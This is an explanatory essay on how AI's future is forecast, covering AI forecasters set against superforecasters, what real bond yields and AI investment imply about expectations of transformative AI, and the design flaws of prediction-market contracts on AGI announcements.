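AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks them on ForecastBench, a set of yes-or-no questions. Dataset questions are about published figures such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still showed a clear human lead on market questions, where superforecasters had a Brier score of roughly 0.039 and the best AI had 0.059.

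By July that lead was gone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model turn them into a final answer. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a gap as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the case for their parity is weaker.

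The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty but concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that the 2024 forecasters had too many questions and too little time, worked alone and barely updated their forecasts. These are fair points, although the company has an interest in making them. In the tournament, using simple averaging instead of the full formula worsened superforecasters' scores by only about 6%. Losing teamwork and updating may have a larger effect, but nobody has measured it on ForecastBench.

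Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by putting people and AI systems, which it calls bots, on the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026 ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and kept the professionals' answers hidden from them. For a question that resolves "yes", the score is

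$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

so a negative number means that the bots gave less weight to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20, which is what the bots would get by typically saying 41% where the professionals said 50%. It was −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, equivalent to 49.9% against 50%. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant.

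Selection mattered for bots as it did for people. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five bots, including the leader, in the top ten of the Metaculus Cup in late August. Anyone can enter the cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

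Some of this accuracy may come from market prices. ForecastBench's organisers found that when they showed GPT-4.5 the market's forecasts, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them and were identical on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve decisions as accurately as the market. According to the system's notes for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. An AI forecast that starts from the market price adds little to that price, and will also miss a rate cut that traders don't expect. Metaculus's design stops bots from copying the professionals, but not from looking up a market price for the same event.

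Nearly all of these contests are short. The Metaculus spring questions ran from January to May, and although ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years away, most of the questions settled so far are its shortest. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but thinks researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. One example is the conditional question, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are hard to score even after the election, because only one of the two possible results will have happened.

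## Bond yields and transformative AI

The contests between markets and polls mostly asked about events weeks or months away, but transformative AI could be years or decades off. Inflation-linked government bonds run for ten, thirty or fifty years, and the yield on one is a real interest rate over that period. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that these yields would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. Yields were low, so by their argument either transformative AI was a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong.

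Expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether people think the outcome will be good or bad. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect humanity to die out have no reason to save for the years after that. In both cases people want to lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher real rate.

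Share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than bond yields as a sign that investors expect transformative AI. Extinction would make the shares worthless, a government might seize the company that builds transformative AI, and that company might not be publicly traded. Even if AI goes well, faster growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall.

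### The formula and an example

The academic version of the essay, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), uses a standard formula for the real interest rate. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v$$

Here $\rho$ is impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption and $v$ is the variance of that growth. The aversion parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if $\gamma$ is 1 and a quarter as much if $\gamma$ is 2. The last term is negative because people who are unsure about the future save more in case it goes badly.

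With impatience of 1%, aversion of 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk or uncertainty, the real interest rate is 3%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year from the fifth year. That change is too large to treat as a small variation around an average, so it is better to calculate directly today's value of a bond that pays one dollar after ten years.

Without the jump, consumption grows by a factor of 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 over the ten years, so a dollar at the end is worth 1/1.22 ≈ 0.82 of a dollar now. With the jump, consumption grows by a factor of 1.02⁵ × 1.30⁵ ≈ 4.10, and a dollar at the end is worth only 0.24. Weighting these by their probabilities and allowing for impatience gives the bond's price:

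$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.820 + 0.2 \times 0.244}{1.01^{10}} \approx 0.638$$

A bond that costs 63.8 cents and pays a dollar after ten years yields about 4.6% a year, 1.6 percentage points more than it would without the chance of a boom. A five-year bond would still yield 3.0%, because it pays out before any boom would begin. The two yields imply a rate of about 6.2% a year for the second five years.

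Average growth in this example is about 6% a year, so the formula would give a yield of about 7% without the uncertainty term. The yield with that term is much lower because people still want savings for the 80% chance that no boom comes. If the 20% chance were of extinction in the fifth year instead, the yield would be about 5.3%, an increase of 2.3 points. No AI scenario with a 20% chance could raise the ten-year yield by more than that, since the most it can do is make the bond's payment worthless.

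The value of a dollar to investors differs between good times and bad. This difference creates a risk premium, which distorts prices when traders use them as probabilities. For safe bonds, the same difference is the signal, because investors care about a safe bond only for what its dollar will be worth to them when it arrives.

### What yields implied in 2022 and since

At the end of 2022, the ten-year and thirty-year US real yields were both 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the United Kingdom had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues modelled how different AI timelines would affect real yields. In their model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until it arrives, and its arrival causes extinction in 15% of cases and growth of 30% a year in the rest. The table shows how many percentage points each timeline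 adds to the thirty-year real yield.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 45% row approximates a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The added yield is a better guide than the level, because even with no chance of transformative AI the model gives a yield of 2.8%, well above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, because real yields in their data had never gone above 5%. The split between good and bad outcomes has little effect on the predicted yield, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the share of extinction cases goes from 0 to 100%.

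Long-term real yields fell for three decades, then rose sharply after the post-pandemic inflation. Rachel (2025) interprets the rise as a sign that investors think higher rates may last. By the end of 2025, according to US Treasury data, the ten-year real yield was about 1.9% and the thirty-year yield about 2.6%. The thirty-year yield had risen by roughly the amount the model associates with a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the ten-year yield had risen by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if AI explained that entire rise, it would correspond to about a 4% chance of the boom in the worked example. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

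### Growth and real yields across countries

The argument depends on real yields rising when people expect faster growth. Earlier studies had found only a weak or negative link. Chow and colleagues think the problem was measurement. Most of those studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation, and many looked at short-term rates. A central bank can raise short-term rates enough to slow the economy, so that high rates are followed by low growth.

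They instead used yields on inflation-linked bonds, adjusted for default risk, and ten-year growth forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth a year, real yields were about 0.6 points higher. For a wider set of up to 89 countries, they subtracted surveyed inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. The link was weaker, at about 0.2 points, and growth forecasts explained only 1% of the variation in yields. When they regressed changes in yields on changes in growth forecasts, the average estimate was about 0.5 points.

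The sign is consistent, but growth forecasts explain little of the movement in yields. The test also covers much smaller changes in growth than transformative AI would bring. Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, to exclude noisy data from crises, then applied the result to a jump of 28 points. An aversion of 0.5 instead of 1 also weakens the signal. In the worked example, the same 20% chance of a boom would then raise the ten-year yield by 1 point, from 2.0% to 3.0%, instead of by 1.6 points.

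There is no direct evidence on extinction risk, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learned how long they were likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond traders would react to a risk nobody has experienced.

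### Reasons to doubt the signal

Low yields show little if bond traders have never considered transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that somebody would then be passing up a great deal of money. A bond's price falls by roughly its duration (about the average wait for its payments) multiplied by the rise in its yield. If long yields rose by 3 points, a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value, and people who had bet against it would gain what it lost. Chow and colleagues put the money at stake at about $1 trillion, counting only US Treasury bonds with more than ten years to run.

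They also cite markets that uncovered secrets. In 1954, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, from which the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium. But some people already knew what the bombs contained, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. It is at least no longer plausible that large investors ignore the question, since the bond manager PIMCO discusses it at length in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. But investors who have studied a question can still be collectively wrong, as they were about interest rates for four decades.

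Bets that take decades to pay off are also hard to profit from. If yields fell by a percentage point before they rose, a bet against bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 20%, and a trader who had borrowed to make it might have to close it at a loss. The winnings are also worth least when the bet succeeds. In the worked example, a dollar in the boom is worth 30% as much as a dollar in year ten without a boom, and after extinction it is worth nothing.

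Chow and colleagues answer that a trader doesn't have to wait for transformative AI, only for other investors to start expecting it. The bet fails if a catastrophe comes so quickly that markets never react, but they think few people should be confident of that. Someone who expects extinction can also borrow. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, repaying a $10 one-year loan at 0% interest costs $5 on average, and borrowing pays off at any interest rate below 100%. This answer is less convincing for ordinary households, because few can borrow at close to the government's rate.

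Another objection is that growth might not make money less valuable to bondholders. If only a small elite got rich, everyone else might keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the elite's wish to borrow would outweigh everyone else's saving. They add that the economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without benefiting many people.

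Growth could also bring new products that keep money valuable. A rich person in 1800 could not buy antibiotics at any price, so an extra dollar today may be worth more than the amount people consume suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues now accept that expected growth would not raise yields if new goods kept the value of money high enough, although expected extinction still would. A reply to the online essay *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* concedes that investors' beliefs can't be read directly from yields, but argues that most investors who expected an AI boom would expect extra money to matter less to them. Low yields would then still be some evidence that few investors expect a boom.

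Many other things move yields, including government deficits, ageing populations and central banks. Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about what has recently influenced the natural rate, the real interest rate that would keep the economy in balance. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe one governor, Stephen Miran, arguing that tariffs and other fiscal policy were strongly lowering the natural rate. Another, Michael Barr, expects AI to raise it because companies will borrow to invest and households will save less if they expect higher wages.

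Chow and colleagues argue that growth of 30% a year would outweigh all of these influences. That is true if investors are nearly certain of such growth, but not if they give it a small chance. In the worked example, a half-point rise in the ten-year yield corresponds to about a 7% chance of the boom. The thirty-year real yield rose by 2 points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve's rate rises. The level of yields is therefore much better evidence that investors do not widely expect transformative AI soon than evidence of whether they put the chance at 2% or 10%.

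### Yields around model releases

Studying short-term changes in yields avoids some of these problems, because deficits and demographics move slowly. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tracked US yields around major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* An earlier version of the paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025.

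On average, long-term yields fell around these releases. At some maturities they fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points), and yields remained lower about six weeks later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news had leaked, since outside experts sometimes get early access. The evaluation group METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

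Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so the six-week periods before and after each release overlap heavily. On average, a trading day in 2025 fell within nearly four of them. To separate the effects, Andrews and Farboodi estimated

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-30}^{30}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\} + \text{error}$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the change in yield on day $t$, $\tau$ runs over the release dates, and $\alpha_j$ is the typical change $j$ trading days after a release (before it, if $j$ is negative). If a day is three days after one release and ten days before another, the equation adds $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_{-10}$. Adding up all the $\alpha_j$ gives the total movement around a typical release. This works only if every release has a similar effect, which Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is an imperfect assumption.

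They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved earlier around the release (17 cases) or later (13 cases). Yields fell clearly around the first group of releases and changed little around the second.

Andrews and Farboodi tested in two ways whether chance could explain the falls. The first test drew random release dates within each year 5,000 times and counted how often they produced movements as large as the real ones. The second kept the real dates but shifted the yield data forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the resulting probabilities, corrected for testing many bonds at once. Chance alone would rarely produce a result below 0.05.

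| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier (17) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Metaculus date moved later (13) | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the 17 releases over the shorter period, and weaker for the full sample over the longer one. Within 15 trading days of a release, the change in the ten-year inflation-linked yield had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the change in the Metaculus date, so yields tended to fall more when the date moved earlier by more. Over 30 days the correlation was weak.

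The pattern did not depend on any one release, including those of 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Yields also fell around the releases in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, though the estimates for individual years were less precise. For longer maturities, the falls remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. But 30 overlapping episodes from one three-year period are a small sample.

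### Why good news about AI might lower yields

These results contradict the simple rule. When a release makes AI progress look faster, investors should expect more growth or a nearer catastrophe, and either should raise yields. Read literally, the rule implies that a typical release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. (The growth figure assumes an aversion of 2. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or abundance so great that money stops mattering.)

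Those amounts become hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of normal growth. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points. In 2022, investors would then have had to put that chance at 2.9% or more for each year beyond the next ten, or about one in four over a decade.

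A change in the probability of extinction can't by itself explain the movements in bond prices. Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one equally worthless, so the ratio of their prices should have stayed the same, but it rose at maturities of nine years or more. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth doesn't seem to explain the falls in yields either. Such uncertainty compounds over time, so yields for the most distant years should have fallen the most, and they did not.

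Economists have proposed three main explanations for how yields could fall even though investors welcome the news. The first is that the gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds may expect their wages to lose value and so save more. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. This requires some limit on borrowing between the two groups, because shareholders would otherwise borrow against their expected gains and push the rate back up.

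Economists disagree about how inequality affects interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing for wealth because it will determine how much AI labour each of them controls. In this model, one-year interest rates reach 10–16% before transformative AI arrives. Like the model discussed above, it assumes that AI's gains go to the wealthy, but the two imply opposite movements in interest rates.

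The second explanation is a rise in demand for safe assets. Ricardo Caballero argues that an AI boom enriches households that save a large share of any extra wealth. Some of those savings go into bonds, which lowers yields. This can happen even when people expect broadly rising consumption, so lower yields don't imply pessimism.

The third possible explanation is government finances. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argued in the newsletter The Two Cents that faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases. If government debt alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but it narrowed slightly around the 17 good-news releases. This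 evidence isn't decisive, because AI news can also make companies' debt look safer.

Bond yields may also depend on who gains from AI. Daniel Björkegren, building on an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would fit the explanation based on who gains if investors expect open models to spread the benefits more widely, but it could also reflect which companies and countries release open models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish their weights, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the falls were less significant.

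None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not clearly rise when the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the date is too narrow a measure of what investors learned. On a separate Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and 0.5 points around the 13 "bad" ones, so the "bad" releases may have been mildly good news. Nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, though, because the forecast stayed above 95% from autumn 2023 and had little room to rise.

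The release results are evidence that investors react to AI, which weakens the objection that traders have never considered it. But if good news about AI can push yields down, low yields can't show that investors expect little from AI.

### Growth inferred from AI investment

Companies' spending on AI gives a very different impression from bond yields. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the observation that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

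Wachter and Wachter then ask how productive AI would have to become to justify the investment projected through 2027. Their model has an AI sector, the rest of the economy and occasional sudden jumps in productivity. To match the projected investment, a jump has to multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. They next assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of the next two years. If the two years are independent, the AI sector has a 25% chance of ending up 2.7 times as productive as before the first jump (no further jumps), a 50% chance of 7.3 times (one more) and a 25% chance of 19.7 times (two more). The model implies high expected economic growth with very large uncertainty around it.

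This method measures what managers appear to believe, assuming they invest rationally. Managers may overinvest because they fear losing to a rival more than wasting money, and railway and telecoms companies have overbuilt before. The five firms also watch one another, so their spending is closer to one opinion than to five. Bond investors have less at stake in any one AI company's success, and bond prices fit most economists' forecasts of modest growth better. But bond investors and economists draw on the same history, which contains no transformative AI.

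High expected growth can also be consistent with low yields, because of the uncertainty term in the interest rate formula. Suppose the worked example, with its 20% chance of a boom, also included a 10% chance that AI goes badly and leaves people's consumption at half today's level after ten years. A dollar would be worth twice as much to people in that outcome as it is now, so savers would pay more for a bond that still pays out. Average growth would be about 5.6% a year, but the ten-year real yield would be 3.0%, the same as without AI.

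## Event contracts on AI milestones

Bond yields reflect investors' beliefs about AI only indirectly. An event contract can be tied to a specific event happening by a set date, such as a company announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Kalshi and Polymarket offer such contracts for real money, and Manifold runs similar markets with play money. Metaculus hosts many of the same questions but isn't a market, since its users state probabilities instead of trading.

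### What people bet on

The largest sums seem to go to questions about the next few weeks. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. Many other contracts ask which company will have the best model on a given day. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that in mid-October, Polymarket's prices gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%.

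"Best" here usually means first place on LMArena, a leaderboard built from the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers to the same request. LMArena gives each model a range of plausible scores, and models whose ranges overlap can share a rank, so ties for first place are common. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, a tie goes to the model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* lists a contract that breaks ties alphabetically by model name. In Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, no outcome paid anything if there was a tie. Two contracts with nearly the same title can therefore pay out differently on the same day.

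The table shows four contracts with later deadlines. The details come from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* and from three sites that reproduce the platforms' rules: ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*

| Contract | Deadline | Price | Total traded | What settles it |
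|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | 12% in June 2026 | $78,000 | News reports of an announcement |
| Any model reaches a set LMArena score | End of 2026 | Depends on the score | $95,000 | The leaderboard, or "no" if it closes for good |
| Anthropic's value when it goes public (Polymarket) | End of 2027 | 65.5% for $1.50–1.75 trillion in November 2026 | $319,000 | The valuation at the share offering |
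| Any company announces AGI (Kalshi) | End of 2030 | 73% in June 2026 | – | An explicit announcement |

These markets are small. Traders exchanged $38 in a day on the LMArena score contract. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks of all kinds, with a median of $82,000 traded, so AI contracts are not unusual in being small.

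The displayed probability may be the midpoint of a wide gap between buying and selling prices, as with Kalshi's thinly traded contracts on economic data. Polymarket showed a 7% chance that Anthropic would go public at $2.00–2.25 trillion, but buying "yes" cost 11.1 cents and buying "no" cost 96.8 cents. Traders could expect to profit only if they thought the chance was below about 3% or above about 11%.

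### The cost of tying up money

Long deadlines widen that gap. Suppose an event has a true 2% chance of happening within ten years, and safe savings earn 4% a year. A "no" contract has a 98% chance of paying a dollar in ten years. About 67.6 cents in savings would grow to a dollar in that time, so the contract is worth 0.98 × 67.6 ≈ 66 cents today. If the platform pays no interest, nobody has a reason to pay more. "Yes" can then stay as high as 34 cents, 17 times the true chance, and nobody would profit from correcting it.

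The price gets that high only if somebody is willing to overpay for "yes". But a few enthusiasts can hold it at 20 or 30 cents, because a sceptic would earn more in a savings account than by betting against them. The sceptic could still profit by selling "no" early if the price of "yes" fell, but that depends on other traders changing their minds.

The problem is smaller when the platform pays interest on money in open positions. If it pays 3% and savings earn 4%, the trader gives up only about 1% a year. The table shows how high the price of "yes" can stay, in cents, at each horizon when the true chance is 2%.

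| Time to settlement | No interest | 3% interest |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| One year | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Five years | 19.5 | 6.6 |
| Ten years | 33.8 | 11.0 |

Kalshi began paying variable-rate interest on both cash and open positions in 2024. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for positions in selected long-dated markets, mostly on politics. Metaculus users stake no money, so they give up no interest while waiting for a question to resolve.

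Even if the platform matches the 4% interest from savings, traders gain little by correcting a small probability that is too high. If "yes" costs 5 cents and the true probability is 2%, someone who pays 95 cents for "no" gains 3 cents on average beyond the interest, or about 0.3% a year over ten years. A trading fee could exceed that gain. This weak incentive adds to the general tendency of Kalshi's traders to overpay for long shots.

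Delay matters much less when the event is likely or the deadline is near. Kalshi's 73% for an AGI announcement by the end of 2030 implies a "no" price of 27 cents. If the stake earned no interest, a trader would gain by buying "no" only if they put the chance of an announcement below about 68%. For Polymarket's 12% in June 2026, with seven months to go, the figure is 10%. The wording of these contracts is a bigger problem than the delay.

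### Who decides what counts as AGI

On both platforms, the AGI contracts pay out when a company announces that it has achieved AGI, whether or not it has. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces the Kalshi contract on OpenAI, which settles on OpenAI's own statement. In April 2026 the contract's prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The US regulator's register, the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists Kalshi's contract under a more accurate title, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

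Kalshi's contract on any company settles as yes only if a company states outright that it has achieved AGI, and "near-AGI" or "AGI-level" doesn't count. The company can be private and fairly obscure, as long as at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or profile. A start-up seeking attention could therefore trigger a yes with a press release, while a leading laboratory that preferred cautious language could build AGI without triggering one.

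The prices are also hard to explain as forecasts of technical progress. In June 2026 they were 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% for before 2030 and 73% for before 2031. These prices imply that if no company has made the announcement by the start of 2029, there is a 19% chance (7 in 36) that one will do so that year. If none has by the start of 2030, the chance for that year is only 7% (2 in 29), even though AI will presumably be better by then. Traders may think that companies will either make the claim soon or avoid the term altogether, or the last contract may trade too little to be priced properly.

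Metaculus ties its AGI questions, which come in a "weak" and a "strong" version, to tests that a system must pass. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the expected wait had fallen from 50 years to about five as of 2025, even for a version that includes robotics. Tests are a better measure of capability, but the answer still depends on which ones the question's writer chose. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere cites a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI in use.

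When a contract's wording is ambiguous, someone has to decide the outcome, and traders start to forecast that decision. On Manifold, the user who created the market normally decides. Kalshi decides for itself if the named source gives no clear answer. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA make the final decision on disputed outcomes by vote (Orrery, 2026).

In comments on the Manifold market *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, which ran to the end of 2025, traders discussed who would sit on OpenAI's board after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The membership mattered because the board would decide whether AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft at the time gave Microsoft no rights to AGI. One trader expected a board under more Microsoft influence to set a higher bar for declaring it. That is a reasonable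 forecast of how the board would decide, but it has little to do with what AI can do.

In the play-money market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader argued that a claim was unlikely because OpenAI reportedly had to earn $100 billion in profits first. Another replied that the rules only required an executive to make the claim. A purchase of 500 units of play money moved the market from 23% to 15%, so one person's reading of the rules could lower the forecast by about a third.

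Contracts on measurable results can also leave out possible winners. Kalshi runs a market on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a set of regularly rewritten tests, on 31 December 2026, with contracts for nine companies. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) notes that all nine contracts pay nothing if any other company wins. In August a model from one unlisted company, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place. A panel of eight forecasters estimated a 9.5% chance that an unlisted company would win. If that was right, a set of all nine contracts was worth 90.5 cents, and prices that added up to a dollar would have overstated the listed companies' chances.

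Exchanges can also reuse one set of terms for many contracts. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms leave blanks for the company, the model and the date. In July 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, warned exchanges that broad filings like this make it harder to check whether each contract has a sound settlement method, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026).

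### Traders who already know

Hundreds of employees may know about a model release before it is announced. Under Kalshi's release terms, the company whose product people are betting on is also the source used to settle the bet. Drew reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Kalshi bars people with such information from trading its contract on whether any company will announce AGI, but a ban is hard to enforce. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) describes a related case in which the authorities accuse a Google employee of betting on Polymarket about what people were searching for on Google.

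Insiders make prices more accurate but trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a firm quotes prices on $1 contracts on whether a model will come out by Friday, and outsiders put the chance at 50%. Of every 100 traders, ten work for the model's developer and know the answer, and the other 90 split evenly between "yes" and "no". If the release is coming, 55 of the 100 will buy "yes", and if it isn't, 45 will. A "yes" order therefore raises the firm's estimate to 55%, so it must charge 55 cents to break even, and the same reasoning applies to "no". Outsiders pay 5 cents more than the fair price on either side, and some will stop trading.

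Accuracy improves most for events the company has already decided, such as a launch next week. No employee knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe in 2035, so prices on such questions don't become more accurate.

### Contracts that cannot pay

The price of a contract that pays a dollar if AI kills everyone would stay close to zero whatever traders believed, because nobody would be left to collect. Even a buyer who is sure of extinction has no reason to buy "yes", and "no" wins whenever anyone survives. Someone who expects extinction could still gain by borrowing money to spend now, but the buyer of a contract has to pay first.

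Extreme abundance causes a milder version of the same problem. As Sempere points out, the rewarding answer to a question about unimaginable wealth is "no", because a prize is worth less to people who are already rich. In the earlier bond example, there was a 20% chance of a boom, in which a dollar would be worth 30% as much as in ordinary times. Leaving interest aside, a contract on that boom would trade at

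$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 cents, although everyone agreed on 20%.

Exchanges can offer a substitute contract that does pay out. Kalshi (2024) notified the regulator of a contract on whether anyone would mention existential AI risk at a White House briefing before a set date. That contract is easy to settle, but it measures what officials and reporters talk about rather than the risk itself. Another option is to ask what a group of forecasters will say in a year about the long-run risk. That question can settle on schedule, but it rewards people for predicting the group's opinion, which could be wrong.

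Scoring without money doesn't solve the problem either. Sempere considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years on average to occur, and until then the forecaster who says 0% has the better record. Even after the catastrophe, the forecaster who says 2% has only a slightly better Brier score. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, their total penalty is 0.98, compared with 1 for the forecaster who always said 0%. Publishing a high risk estimate may also lead people to reduce the risk, which would make a good forecast look like a false alarm.

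### How accurate AI forecasts have been

The most direct measurements of accuracy on AI questions come from Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that had funded a tournament on AI progress there, published an analysis of 69 settled questions out of 111. The questions covered test results, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators. The score compares the probability that the combined forecast gave to the actual value with the probability that value would have had if every value in the allowed range were equally likely. A score above zero means the forecast beat that baseline.

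Forecasts on the AI questions scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site with numerical answers. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the baseline. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier, smaller set of AI questions and averaged 1.77 on the 11 with numerical answers. Metaculus reviewed 152 AI questions and also found that forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average.

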